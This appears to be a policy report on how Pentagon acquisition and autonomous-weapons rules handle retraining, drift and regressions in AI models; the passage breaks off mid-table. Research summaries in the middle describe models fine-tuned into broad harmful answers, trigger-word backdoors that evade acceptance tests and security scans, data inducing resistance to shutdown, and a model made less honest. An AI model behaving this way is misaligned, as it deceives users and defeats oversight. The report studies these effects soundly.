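# How procurement and certification rules handle AI systems that keep changing

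## What fixed-specification approval assumes and what an AI model update changes

As buyers, governments contract for aircraft, radios and software, and accept or refuse what the supplier delivers. As regulators, they decide whether a company may sell a heart monitor or a car to the public. The rules for both roles developed around manufactured objects. An authority fixes a specification, the maker tests one version of the product against it, and any later change counts as an exception that somebody has to justify. The rules on these exceptions, called change control, set out which changes need review, what evidence they need and who approves them.

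Learned systems, AI products whose behavior comes at least partly from a model trained on data, strain fixed-specification approval because their makers keep changing them. The maker may retrain, adjust or replace the model many times after the product enters use, and a description of what the engineers did is a poor guide to how the new version will behave. The approving authority then has to decide how much of the evidence from the original approval still applies.

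### How approval works for a brake or a radio

Approval of a car's brakes starts with a requirement that can be tested, for example that the car must stop from 100 km/h within 70 meters, and within some longer distance after a series of hard stops has heated the discs. The maker designs the brakes to meet that requirement and then freezes the design, after which any change to the drawings, materials or part numbers must be recorded. The maker next builds a representative unit with production materials and tooling, and testers put it through the required stops on a track. If it passes, the authority or the customer accepts the design. After that, the maker only has to show that each new unit matches the accepted one, usually by inspecting samples from the production line.

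The party that decides whether a product is acceptable varies. Under type approval, common for vehicles outside the United States, a public authority approves the design before the maker sells any units. American carmakers self-certify that their cars meet the standards, and the authority acts afterward if a car does not. Military buyers often add operational testing, in which typical users try the system under realistic conditions.

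After a product is approved, an engineer who wants to change it, for example by using a cheaper brake pad, files a request that lists the affected parts. A review board then checks whether the change alters the form, fit or function of anything. A new pad compound changes friction, heat and wear but not the steering, so testers repeat the stopping tests and skip the steering tests. A military radio with a new power amplifier is retested for output power, stray emissions and battery life, while its earlier keypad results remain valid.

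The filter saves a great deal of money, and four properties of products like brakes and radios make it sound. Units from one line are nearly identical, so one can stand in for thousands. Between modifications, a unit changes only through wear, which engineers can measure and cover with a replacement interval. Parts act on one another through connections that a drawing shows (force, heat, current), so an engineer can trace how far a change's effects reach. Performance also varies smoothly. A brake that stops a car in 60 meters from 100 km/h and in 38 from 80 km/h will not need 200 meters from 90, so a few tests with some margin cover the speeds in between.

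Ordinary software breaks the smoothness assumption, since one wrong character can crash a program, but programmers can read the code and trace which function calls which. They can't do this with a learned system, because an algorithm derives the decision logic from data and the result is "essentially a black box" (Chandrasekaran, Cody and colleagues, 2023). *Test & Evaluation Best Practices for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems*, their report from Virginia Tech's National Security Institute, lists the problems this causes for testing: the range of possible inputs is too large to cover, testers often have no reliable right answer to compare with, and the same input can produce different outputs on different runs.

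### The ways a learned system changes

Retraining means training a model again on new or additional data to produce a new version. For example, a medical software company might add last year's scans from three more hospitals. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, more specific data set. Many products are now built on another company's general-purpose base model, and the product's maker may choose to move to the supplier's next release, or may have to when the supplier retires the old one.

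A maker can also leave the model alone and change what surrounds it, such as the threshold, the score above which the software raises an alarm. This update most resembles a change to a brake, because if the maker lowers the threshold and the scores stay the same, every case that used to raise an alarm still does, and the only drawback is more false alarms. The effects of new written instructions to a language model are harder to predict, because no simple rule connects the wording to the answers.

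Some systems learn during use. *Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems* (Goodman, O'Shea and colleagues, 2023) describes a design for the US Navy, which wants cameras to track aircraft on carrier decks. Engineers usually train a model, test it and then stop changing its weights, the numbers set by training. A continually learning model keeps adjusting its weights from incoming data, and it can suffer catastrophic forgetting, in which learning new material destroys performance on the old. It also gives a review board no distinct update to assess. The Navy design gets around this by keeping two sets of weights. The active set learns, and it replaces the reserved set only after it meets performance standards and, if the operator has switched that option on, a human supervisor approves. In effect, the design turns continuous learning back into a series of separate updates.

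Drift is the opposite case, in which the system stays the same but its performance falls because the world or the inputs have changed. The same Navy team trained a small image classifier on handwritten digits tilted by up to 10 degrees. It scored 100% on digits tilted 10 to 20 degrees but 22% on digits tilted 90 to 120 degrees, where guessing would score about 10%. The classifier was a toy, trained on 80 images, but the example shows why banning updates does not preserve the approved performance. A rule that makes retraining slow or expensive also keeps a drifting system in service longer.

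Customers of hosted AI models may not know which of these things has happened. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models over the internet. All nine offered dated or otherwise versioned model names, and five documented a name that allows version pinning, which keeps customers on one version until they agree to move. No company published enough for an outsider to confirm that the model it serves is the one described in its safety documents. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, offered a model continuously under the name "deepseek-chat" from May 2024 while the model behind the name went through several versions. Providers can also change the filters, the instructions or the routing of requests between models, and Abraham and Bucknall note that governance rules mostly apply to the model's weights and not to these other parts.

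Researchers often call a change in a model's behavior "drift," although an undisclosed update may be the cause. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a test by Kirgis and colleagues, who examined ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name. In long conversations, the balance of harmful to helpful behavior had reversed. A buyer who had tested the first version would have had valid results for a product that was no longer sold.

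### Why "which parts does it touch?" fails for a trained model

A neural network does not have separate parts for separate functions, as a car has for braking and steering. It holds millions or billions of weights, and nearly every answer draws on a large share of them. Training adjusts the weights to reduce error on the training data, and nothing in that procedure protects behavior the data do not cover. Experiments from 2026 suggest that a reviewer cannot reliably judge what an update affects from how much of the model changed or from what the new training data were about.

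In *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, Paramkusham (2026) fine-tuned three small models on ordinary health, legal and finance data in 216 runs. The method left the original weights unchanged and trained a small add-on, equal to between 0.24% and 0.41% of the model's parameters. Gemma-2 2B's score on a benchmark of truthful answers, which runs from 0 to 1, fell by 0.056 to 0.069 after the health and finance training. Llama 3.2 1B's score rose by about 0.02 after the legal and finance training. So an add-on of less than half a percent of the parameters changed the models' truthfulness, which the training did not target, and the direction depended on the model.

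The subject of the training data is an even worse guide to what an update will change. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's language model GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic programming tasks whose answers all contained security holes, with no comment on them. As expected, the new version wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on held-out tasks. The team then asked both versions selected questions unrelated to programming, such as what they would do as ruler of the world, and used a second model to grade the answers for harm. The fine-tuned version gave harmful or malicious answers 20% of the time, and the original 0%. With the later GPT-4.1, the rate after fine-tuning was about 50%. The researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

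In the control experiments, the effect did not appear in models fine-tuned on secure code, or in models fine-tuned on the same insecure code when the user in each example had asked for it, for instance to teach a class. A reviewer would therefore see identical code, and identical entries on a form listing the affected functions, for two updates that produced very different products. The team also built models that misbehave only when a particular trigger word appears, and these would pass an acceptance test that did not include the word.

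Training data that look normal can also have harmful side effects like those of sabotaged code, which no sensible supplier would use. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) used software to search for small, normal-looking data sets, of about 150 examples each, that change a model's behavior on another subject. The search produced 6,575 of them, covering eight behaviors such as recommending self-harm or resisting shutdown. When machine learning researchers tried to predict the effects of 64 data sets, they picked the right behavior in 63% of trials, against 50% for guessing, while a leading AI model scored 86%. Because the search selected for surprising effects, these figures don't show how often normal data have such effects. They also report a case from normal business, in which a business-skills data set made Anthropic's Claude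 Opus 4.7 less honest, a change discovered only after release.

Researchers disagree about how large and how common such effects are. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on thirteen data sets known to cause the effect. They measured eight kinds of bad behavior before and after, on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 the worst possible result. The average shift ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, though some of the latter may be plain loss of ability. Matched data sets with harmless answers caused almost no shift. The team also found that one overall score can hide changes in particular behaviors. Averaged over the eight models, the insecure-code training scored 0.00 on the eight questions from the original experiment but shifted discriminatory answers by 0.18.

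Other groups think the phenomenon less mysterious, or less robust, than its name suggests:

- In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), insecure-code training caused significant misalignment in only 28% of combinations of model and random seed, and stopping the training early avoided 71% of it. Training on reckless medical advice caused it in all twelve models, and there early stopping did not help.
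- Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the effect but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the data.
- Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, could partly predict it. The closer a test question lay to the training data in the model's internal representation, the more harmful the answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of -0.73 between distance and harm.

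The last result is the most useful to a regulator because it hints that a measured distance could replace the list of affected parts and show where to test hardest. But it comes from deliberately harmful training data, and nobody has shown that it works for routine updates. The evidence on routine updates is mixed. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), medical fine-tuning made one family of models consistently safer and three others less safe. A reviewer who knows only that an update "adds medical knowledge" therefore cannot tell whether it made the model safer or less safe.

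### Better on average, worse on cases that used to work

Suppose a maker has 1,000 test cases. The old version of its model fails 50, the new one fails 40, and 20 cases fail on both.

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 930 | 20 | 950 |
| Old version wrong | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Total | 960 | 40 | 1,000 |

An update might raise a model's accuracy on 1,000 test cases from 95% to 96% by fixing 30 cases and breaking 20 that used to work. Those 20 new errors are called regressions. The accuracy figures alone, which amount to 50 failures before the update and 40 after, are consistent with anywhere from 0 to 40 regressions. The only way to find the number is to run both versions on the same cases and compare the results case by case. Regressions also do harm out of proportion to their number. A radiologist who has used the old version for a year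 knows roughly where to distrust it, but the 20 new failures are in cases where the radiologist has learned to trust it.

Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, counted regressions in real releases. They ran six benchmarks on five pairs of successive versions from four families of open language models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters. From Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems rose by 4.8 points, but the new version failed 85 of the 1,047 problems that the old one had solved (8.1%). From Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3, scores on a programming test rose by 2.8 points, but the new version failed 40 of the 296 tasks that the old one had solved (13.5%). The lowest regression rate was 2.6%, slightly higher than the 2.1% in the example above. The most extreme case was Mistral's version 0.3, which gained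 1.8 points on harder mathematics but failed 248 of the 449 problems that version 0.2 had solved (55.2%).

Some of this is noise, because Sheng and Lu took one answer per question from each version, and when a model is uncertain, chance may decide whether its answer is right. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, asked two of the same pairs of models 2,000 multiple-choice questions, ten times each. Single-answer tests flagged some changes that were only chance and missed others that were real. But the main pattern held, and a small average gain was still the net result of many improvements and many deteriorations. The losses clustered by subject, with Llama 3.1 worse at physics and Qwen 3 worse at law, though both had improved overall.

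Image classifiers regress too. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) describes one way this happens. When an update adds new categories, the boundaries between the existing ones move closer together, and even confident, correct classifications can become wrong. A target-recognition system that learns a new vehicle type could start misidentifying some vehicles it used to recognize.

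Sheng and Lu looked for a warning sign that would identify the cases an update was about to break, but no single sign worked across tasks and updates. They also tested a partial rollback. A rollback returns a fielded system to its previous version, and in this partial form the software sent only the riskiest tenth of requests to the old model. Of the three trials they report in detail, one gave a clear net gain. In the others, the new model's correct answers that were lost by using the old model canceled out or outweighed the errors it fixed.

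### What a full retest costs

If neither the parts list nor the average score is reliable, the cautious course is to test the whole system again at every update. Statistics sets the price. Let *p* be the highest failure rate the authority will tolerate, and suppose the system really does fail that often. The chance that it gets through *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 - *p*)^*n*. The authority wants that chance to be no more than 5%, so that a clean record gives 95% confidence that the true rate is below *p*. Solving for *n* gives

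n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 - p)

To show a failure rate below 1 in 100, the formula gives 299 trials without a failure. The number rises to 2,995 for 1 in 1,000 and almost 30,000 for 1 in 10,000. Allowing one failure at the 1-in-1,000 level raises the requirement to about 4,700 trials. Brakes can be tested with only a few stops because physics predicts how they will perform under conditions between those tested, but there is no such guarantee for how a learned system will behave between tested inputs.

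Under a strict rule, the maker must repeat the 2,995 trials for every version, because the earlier trials tested a model that is no longer in use. If the system may fail at most once in 1,000 uses, monthly updates require about 36,000 trials a year. Even a system that fails only once in 10,000 uses, ten times better than required, has only a 74% chance of completing 2,995 trials without a failure, and less than a 3% chance of doing so twelve times in a row.

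Running 3,000 trials may take an afternoon for software that reads stored images with known answers, but it is impractical when each trial is a missile launch or a scan that needs a biopsy to confirm it. Reusing the same cases for each update reduces the work, but developers gradually tune the model to a test set they keep seeing. A non-inferiority test, which checks only whether the new version is worse than the old by more than a set margin, also takes less testing. For yes-or-no decisions, a maker can reduce the work further by running both versions on unlabeled inputs and having experts check only the cases where they disagree, which is 50 out of 1,000 in the example above. This finds every regression in the sample but misses the 20 failures the versions share.

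An authority facing the cost of fully retesting every update can forbid updates and accept any drift in performance. Aviation guidance in effect does this by accepting only models frozen before approval. Otherwise, the authority has to allow some updates after less than a full retest and specify in writing which ones.

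## The Pentagon's Software Acquisition Pathway

Since 2020, the US Department of Defense has had a Software Acquisition Pathway for buying software that is expected to keep changing. Programs on the pathway must keep releasing new versions, and most of the checking happens as part of the release process. This makes the pathway the natural choice for a military AI model that needs regular retraining. But the department wrote the rules for code that programmers can read, and they don't specify when a new version of a model needs more scrutiny than an ordinary release.

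### Milestones and the alternative

The Defense Department buys fighters and warships through a process called major capability acquisition. (The Department of the Air Force's *Major Capability Acquisition* (2022) reprints the Defense Department's instruction with Air Force additions.) A senior official, the decision authority, reviews the program at three milestones. At Milestone A, the official approves spending to mature the technology. Milestone B approval allows full development against a baseline of cost, schedule and performance, and Milestone C approval allows production to start. Typical users must then complete an operational test before full-rate production begins. As with the car brake, the test serves as evidence for every unit built afterward.

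The sequence suits software badly. Copying a program costs almost nothing, so the production decision matters little, and users are poor judges of requirements written years before they see the software.

Congress ordered an alternative in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2020. DoD responded with Instruction 5000.87, *Operation of the Software Acquisition Pathway* (2020). The pathway is one of six in the system governed by DoD's *Operation of the Adaptive Acquisition Framework* (2020). Programs can use it for applications (software on commercial hardware or in the cloud) and for software embedded in weapons, which must keep to the weapon's test schedule. In both cases the program is exempt from the old process for approving joint military requirements, and the department does not treat it as a major program, whatever its cost.

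### Planning, then releases

In the planning phase the program office writes the documents that will govern the software later. Five must be ready before the execution phase can begin:

- The capability needs statement sets out what users need, in order of priority.
- The user agreement commits the operational side to supplying people for feedback and testing. It also settles who decides that a release is ready for use.
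- The acquisition strategy covers contracts, risks, security and the schedule of deliveries.
- The test strategy identifies the independent testers and the methods. For programs on its oversight list, the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation has the final word on this document.
- The cost estimate needs an update every year.

The program also writes an intellectual property strategy, which covers rights to the software, and a product support strategy, which covers its upkeep. Both matter more when the software contains a trained model.

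In the execution phase, the team first builds a minimum viable product, an early version that users can try and correct. If that version is not good enough for real operations, the team develops it into a minimum viable capability release. An applications program must get this release to operational users within a year of first committing money to the new software. After that, it must deliver new capability at least once a year, with security fixes in between as needed. Users assess at least annually whether the improvements were worth the cost. Embedded software may go to a test environment instead while the weapon around it is still in development.

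This reverses the milestone system's approach to change. A program that delivers nothing new for a year breaks the rule, while a team that collects fresh sensor data, retrains its model every quarter, runs automated tests and ships the result is doing what the instruction encourages. However, the instruction's procedures contain no provision for learned systems, so a new version of a model goes through the same pipeline as a fix to a software menu.

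### Continuous authorization to operate

Before software can run on a military network, an authorizing official must accept the security risk in writing. This authority to operate has traditionally rested on an assessment at a single point in time. The program documents its security controls, assessors check them, and the official signs, typically for up to three years. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), a Navy officer's paper for program managers, puts the wait at three to six months or longer in the Army, Navy and Air Force. If a program had to wait that long for each version, it could field between two and four versions a year. In the Army, approval for the headquarters network doesn't carry over to devices in the field, which need their own assessment.

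Continuous authorization to operate removes much of this wait. The official approves the team and its tools, automated tests and monitoring, and releases that go through that pipeline can then go live without a new signature each time. Instruction 5000.87 directs programs to work toward it, or a faster form of accreditation, wherever practicable.

Continuous authorization solves the scheduling problem for a learned system, but it does not establish how the system will behave. Security tools look for known vulnerabilities, unsafe libraries and misconfigured servers. A retrained targeting model can pass all these checks and still misidentify vehicles that the previous version recognized. The models that Betley and colleagues trained to misbehave at a trigger word might also pass, because the fault is in their weights rather than in code that a scanner reads.

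### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

As of September 2026, DoD's official list of instructions still showed the October 2020 text of Instruction 5000.87, without amendments, but the rules around it have changed considerably. In March 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the pathway the preferred route for all software development, including software in weapons. He also made two flexible contracting methods the default: commercial solutions openings, in which companies propose products for a broadly described problem, and other transactions, which are agreements outside most standard procurement regulations. A wider overhaul in November 2025 put new executives in charge of whole portfolios of related programs. The administration now calls the department the Department of War, so newer documents carry the prefix DoW.

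According to the Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log*, a new joint requirements process replaced the old one on January 15, 2026. Instruction 5000.87 still exempts software programs from the old process. The department also amended the framework instruction in April 2026.

The most important change for AI is Instruction 8430.01, DoW's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), in force since September 8. It confirms the pathway as the preferred route and directs the services to build systems with AI under 5000.87. For each AI-enabled capability, the services must define measurable performance benchmarks, verify before deployment that the results are satisfactory, and monitor the benchmarks for as long as the system operates. The older instruction called only for general monitoring of a program's health, performance and security.

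The new instruction still sets no level of decline at which a program must retrain, retest or withdraw a model. It also leaves unclear whether "before deployment" means the first fielding or every new version. Benchmarks can miss regressions because a score is usually an average, which can rise even when a new version does worse on some cases.

The instruction requires software teams to keep a record of models, versions and significant data sets, but only those "used to generate or test software." That wording fits coding assistants better than a model inside the finished product. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, reported the instruction mainly as a set of rules for writing code with AI, and most of the instruction's AI section covers that. On a narrow reading, a program could comply without recording which data produced its own targeting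 model.

Congress has also added requirements through the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026. According to Courtney, the department must write a security policy covering threats such as model tampering, and must set up a cross-functional team by June 2026 to develop standards for model performance and testing. The pressure for speed comes from Hegseth's January 2026 memorandum, which sets a 30-day target for fielding new commercial models.

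### Which budget pays for retraining

Funding rules can stall an update even when testing does not. Congress gives the department separate appropriations for research and development, for procurement, and for operations and maintenance, and the department cannot legally spend one on the purposes of another. Programs generally have two years to commit development funds, three for procurement funds, and one for operations and maintenance funds.

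Development, production and maintenance are easy to tell apart for a truck. They are harder to separate for ordinary software, where correcting a fault usually counts as maintenance and adding a capability as development. Retraining an AI model can do both at once. If an image classifier starts missing enemy vehicles because their crews have changed the camouflage, retraining it to restore its accuracy looks like maintenance. But if the new images also include a vehicle type the model had not been trained to recognize, the same training run adds a capability and looks like development. Extra computing hardware for retraining may need procurement money.

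The program office has to choose a funding category before work begins, and a wrong choice can break the law. The department starts preparing a budget roughly two years before it can spend the money, but a model can drift without that much warning. If the development account is empty, the office can't use money left in the maintenance account for development until officials get permission to move it.

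Instruction 5000.87 can only advise programs to plan around the split between appropriations, because merging them would take an act of Congress. Its product support strategy treats software as evolving throughout its life, without separate phases for acquisition and upkeep, and it advises program managers to consider activities that span several appropriations. Since fiscal year 2021, Congress has let a small group of pilot programs pay for development, purchase and upkeep of software from a single budget line. The 2026 instruction makes the under secretary for acquisition responsible for aligning budgets with continuous delivery, but it contains no mechanism for doing so.

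### Who holds the training data

Contracts can block an update even when funding is available. To retrain a model, a team needs the current weights, the labeled training data, the instructions that the labelers followed and the training settings. If the contractor keeps these, the government has to buy every update from that contractor or start again with another company. With only the weights, the government could fine-tune the model on new data, but without the old data to mix in, it would run a higher risk of the catastrophic forgetting that Goodman and colleagues' Navy design guards against.

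Under Instruction 5000.87, the intellectual property strategy must include, as far as practicable, negotiation for regular delivery of source code, build scripts, test results and data sets. The stated purposes are to integrate, test, debug, deploy and operate the software. Retraining isn't listed, and a contractor could reasonably argue that nobody needs the training set to operate a finished model. The instruction is most specific about source code written at government expense, all of which program managers should obtain. Having that code makes it much easier for another company to take over conventional software. It helps less with a learned system, because the code is mostly the program that ran the training, and the system's behavior depends on the weights and the data.

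The 2026 instruction is somewhat stronger. It requires enough rights for long-term "operation, maintenance, modification, and cybersecurity," and retraining is plausibly a modification. By default, source code, documentation, algorithms and data schemas should be reusable across the department, with unlimited rights or at least rights for government purposes. The list omits training data and weights, however, and a data schema describes only how data are laid out. The commercial route the department now prefers may also make both harder to obtain, because companies that sell access to closed models do not normally hand over their training data or weights.

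Rights are also of little use if the data are incompatible. Courtney gives the example of a Navy model trained on maritime sonar, which the Army could adapt only with its own data. If the two services label their data by different conventions or store them in different formats, the Army can't begin fine-tuning. The mismatch also delays independent testing, because the receiving service must first reformat its test data. Department test rules also require government test data to be independent of the contractor's training data, and testers would struggle to confirm this without seeing the training data or a good record of them.

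### A targeting aid and a flight planner

*Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026), the closest study of the pathway and AI, examines whether a program office can find its way through these rules. Lugo and Davis took two notional programs through the planning phase to see what guidance the rules would give the people doing the work. They assembled 20 documents as of November 2025, including Instruction 5000.87, service regulations, and AI guidance that carries less formal weight.

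The first program is a targeting aid, loosely based on Project Maven, the Pentagon's best-known effort to analyze imagery with AI. It combines camera images, radar and signals intelligence to recommend targets to a human operator, who makes the decision. It has to run on local hardware near the fighting, with poor or no connections, so even delivering an update takes planning. The second is a flight planner that computes fuel-efficient routes from aircraft performance, airspace restrictions and weather. It contains no learned model, and mission planners check each route before it goes to the crew. The flight planner serves as a control, to show whether any vagueness in the rules is a problem with the pathway generally or comes from the AI.

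Lugo and Davis started with ten possible episodes and kept the five that covered the widest range without overlapping. For each, they listed the planning documents the program must produce and checked whether the rules specify their contents. A rating of "explicit" means the rules include a direct mandate, an assigned role, a decision trigger or required content. "Partial" means relevant guidance exists but lacks the detail or triggers to manage the risk consistently. "Absent" means the rules give no relevant guidance.

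| Episode | Rating for the targeting aid | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Data and data rights | Partial | Required content on the origin, labeling quality and versions of training data |
| Testing and assurance | Explicit | AI test guidance sits outside the core instructions |
| Security and traceability | Partial | A record linking each release to its data, weights and settings |
| Life-cycle management | Partial | Triggers for retraining and renewed approval, and criteria for drift |
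| Human oversight | Partial | A review gate that checks use limits and the means of override |

The study rated no episode as absent. The existing rules were generally good enough for the flight planner in all five episodes. That contrast is the study's best evidence that the same flexible documents that work well for an ordinary program leave gaps when the product contains a trained model.

The ratings are also somewhat generous because they credit all the documents together. Lugo and Davis rated testing "explicit" only because they counted guidance from the Pentagon's chief AI office on judging systems whose outputs vary. A program office that reads just the core instructions could miss that guidance and write pass-or-fail tests suited to conventional code.

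The life-cycle episode bears most directly on updates. Part of it scored well because OMB Memorandum M-25-22, the White House budget office's guidance on buying AI, supports contract terms on monitoring, rollback and the standards a new version must meet. But Lugo and Davis could not find anywhere a baseline for detecting that the inputs have shifted, or a threshold at which falling performance requires a program to retrain or seek renewed approval. They warn of "procedural flattening," in which a team handles a material change to a model as an ordinary software update and skips the performance checks that the change needs.

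For example, a quarterly release might contain twelve bug fixes, a new map display and a retrained vehicle detector. It could pass its automated tests and security scan and be covered by the continuous authorization. Everyone involved could act openly and still not consider whether the detector should go back to independent testers, because no document requires them to.

The gap in traceability would make a serious mistake by the targeting aid harder to investigate and correct. The team might be unable to tell whether a software exploit, poisoned training data or a compromised model from a supplier caused it. They might also have no known-good combination of data, weights and settings to roll back to.

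A program office may write its own triggers into its plans, and the department usually responds to vague rules by saying that programs should tailor them. Lugo and Davis reply that the government has to know what to ask for. An office without that knowledge will probably accept whatever the contractor proposes, and a good solution in one office won't spread to others.

Both programs in the study are invented. The author with experience in defense acquisition assigned all the ratings alone, so the study doesn't measure whether another expert would agree. The analysis ends with the planning phase, before any model has changed, so procedural flattening remains a prediction. Lugo and Davis think their results apply less well to office chatbots and to autonomous systems, and autonomous weapons have their own directive. The September 2026 instruction came too late for them to include. Its duty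 to monitor benchmarks would strengthen the life-cycle episode, but that duty has no trigger attached, so "partial" still seems like the right rating.

They propose adding a third path to the pathway, alongside those for applications and embedded software. Programs on it would have to write a data annex covering their training and test data, and a product support strategy that defines triggers for monitoring, retraining, rollback and renewed authorization. The programs would also have to link data versions to model weights and pass a review of human oversight.

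### What auditors have found

Evidence from programs comes mainly from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, and little of it concerns AI models. Lugo and Davis cite an earlier GAO review that found that programs were adopting modern software practices inconsistently, despite the new policies. GAO's 2025 annual assessment covered the Pentagon's most expensive weapons, on which the Pentagon plans to spend nearly $2.4 trillion. GAO described these weapons as more dependent on software than ever, but still found slow, linear development.

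Little had improved a year later. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that some of the costliest programs were delaying milestones. More programs were using the "middle tier" route, which is meant to produce prototypes or fielded equipment within five years, but some had entered it with immature technology. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to ‘struggle’ with key weapons development timelines* (2026) noted that, according to the same assessment, the average time needed to deliver a capability had risen. On December 3, 2026, GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* added that the services' reforms of requirements and portfolio management risk missing their goals.

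These findings mostly concern hardware-heavy programs. A program on the software pathway may do better, but that is hard to know from outside. Programs on the pathway report data to the Pentagon's acquisition office twice a year, but the department uses the data to monitor the pathway as a whole, not to oversee individual programs. The department is also extending the approach to older systems, as AFCEA's *DOD Strives To Revolutionize Software Acquisition* describes, and the contracts and data rights for those systems predate the approach.

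The findings on staff matter more for who would catch a flattened model update. Scanlon (2026), in *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, reports GAO's conclusion that cuts to the testing workforce have let weapons reach troops with undocumented shortfalls in effectiveness and survivability. The office that has overseen the responsible use of AI since 2022 had filled three of its ten authorized posts by February 2026, according to Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*. Vague rules can work if experienced people interpret them, but the Pentagon is short of such people.

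### Should AI have its own track?

There is a good case for keeping AI under the general software rules. A separate track would need a test for which programs belong on it, and programs can change. The flight planner could gain a learned model of weather delays in its fourth release, years after its managers chose the ordinary path. Most of the targeting aid is conventional software, such as displays, data links and user accounts, and its users are better off if fixes to those parts continue to arrive quickly. A new track would also add to the 20 documents that program offices already struggle to use, in a department that has trouble carrying out its existing reforms. Lugo and Davis accept part of this argument, since they propose changes within the pathway rather than a new one.

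The argument for general rules is weakest on which changes should trigger new testing, because a rule that treats a retrained model like ordinary code will tend to test the model too little.

Tying the requirement to the component would avoid most of the sorting problem. On any acquisition path, a release that changes a model's weights, base model, thresholds or instructions would need a case-by-case comparison with the old version, while the rest of the release could proceed normally. The program would still have to decide in advance how many regressions, and in which kinds of cases, would send the model back to independent testers. Neither the department's instructions nor Lugo and Davis give a figure, which would have to differ between a tool that sorts maintenance requests and one that recommends targets.

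## Directive 3000.09 and retrained autonomous weapons

When a weapon chooses its own targets, nobody checks the model's judgment before the weapon acts on it, so an untested update can do more damage than it would in a targeting aid. The Department of Defense's rules for such weapons are in *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, which was first issued in 2012 and whose current text took effect on January 25, 2023. The directive applies on every acquisition path, including the Software Acquisition Pathway. Unlike the pathway's rules, it lists kinds of change that require senior officials to approve a weapon again, but it does not specify whether retraining is one of them.

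### Which weapons need senior approval

Under the directive, an autonomous weapon can, once activated, select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. Lugo and Davis's targeting aid counts as semi-autonomous because a person makes the decision.

The directive permits both kinds but requires most autonomous weapons to pass a senior review twice. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve the weapon before formal development. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. At that stage the officials verify, among other things, that testing was realistic, that lawyers have reviewed the weapon, and that monitoring will detect changes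 in the weapon's environment, data inputs and use.

Semi-autonomous weapons don't need the senior review, and neither do some human-supervised defensive systems, such as those that shoot down missiles aimed at a crewed ship. The directive's testing and legal rules still cover all of these. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review for any weapon in cases of urgent military need, but the waiver clause doesn't cover the testing rules.

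There is almost no public evidence of how the review works. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that the directive had not yet required any weapon to go through it. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies wrote in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* (2022) that no part of the department had even tried to take a weapon through the review. He also quoted an Army colonel in charge of counter-drone requirements who wrongly believed the policy demanded a human decision before every attack. After the 2023 revision, the Pentagon declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

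### Changes that reopen the approval

A modified version of an approved weapon has to pass both reviews again if any of five things "substantially differ" from what the officials approved:

- the system's algorithms
- its intended missions
- its intended operating environments
- its intended targets
- the countermeasures it is expected to meet

The difference must also be large enough to put the weapon outside the scope of the earlier approval, so the wording of that approval is very important. A weapon approved for use against "military vehicles" can receive many more updates without leaving that scope than one approved for use against two named types of tank.

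The directive does not define "algorithm" or "substantially." For a learned system, "algorithm" could mean the training procedure, which usually stays the same between versions, or the trained model, which changes with each retraining. Retraining never meets this criterion under the first reading, and under the second it depends on how much change counts as "substantially" different. A program office can ask a working group of policy, legal, testing and AI officials whether its weapon needs the review, but the group advises only on request.

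It is also unclear when the first of the two new reviews, which comes before formal development, would take place for a retrained system. Formal development begins at Milestone B for the largest programs and after a preliminary design review for others, and a retraining run has neither.

Legal review has a lower threshold. The military services must have lawyers review the "acquisition, procurement, or modification" of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons for consistency with domestic and international law, in particular the law of war. The clause doesn't include the word "substantially," so read literally it would cover every retrained version, although the directive leaves the procedure to other documents. A lawyer can't judge a new set of weights by reading it, so a legal review of a retrained model would depend heavily on test results.

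### Operating states and trained models

The directive's testing rules also cover smaller changes. After a weapon's initial operational test, any further change must be tested enough to ensure that "critical safety features have not been degraded." The testing must also identify any new operating states. Each new or revised state needs its own tests, and a change to the state transition matrix may require a new operational test of the whole system. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who heads the Pentagon's independent test office, directs this work.

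An operating state is a value, or a set of values, that records the status of the system. The state transition matrix sets out which states can follow which. For an invented loitering munition, a drone that circles an area before diving on a target, a simplified matrix might look like this:

| From | To transit | To search | To track | To attack | To abort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transit | – | yes | no | no | yes |
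| Search | no | – | yes | no | yes |
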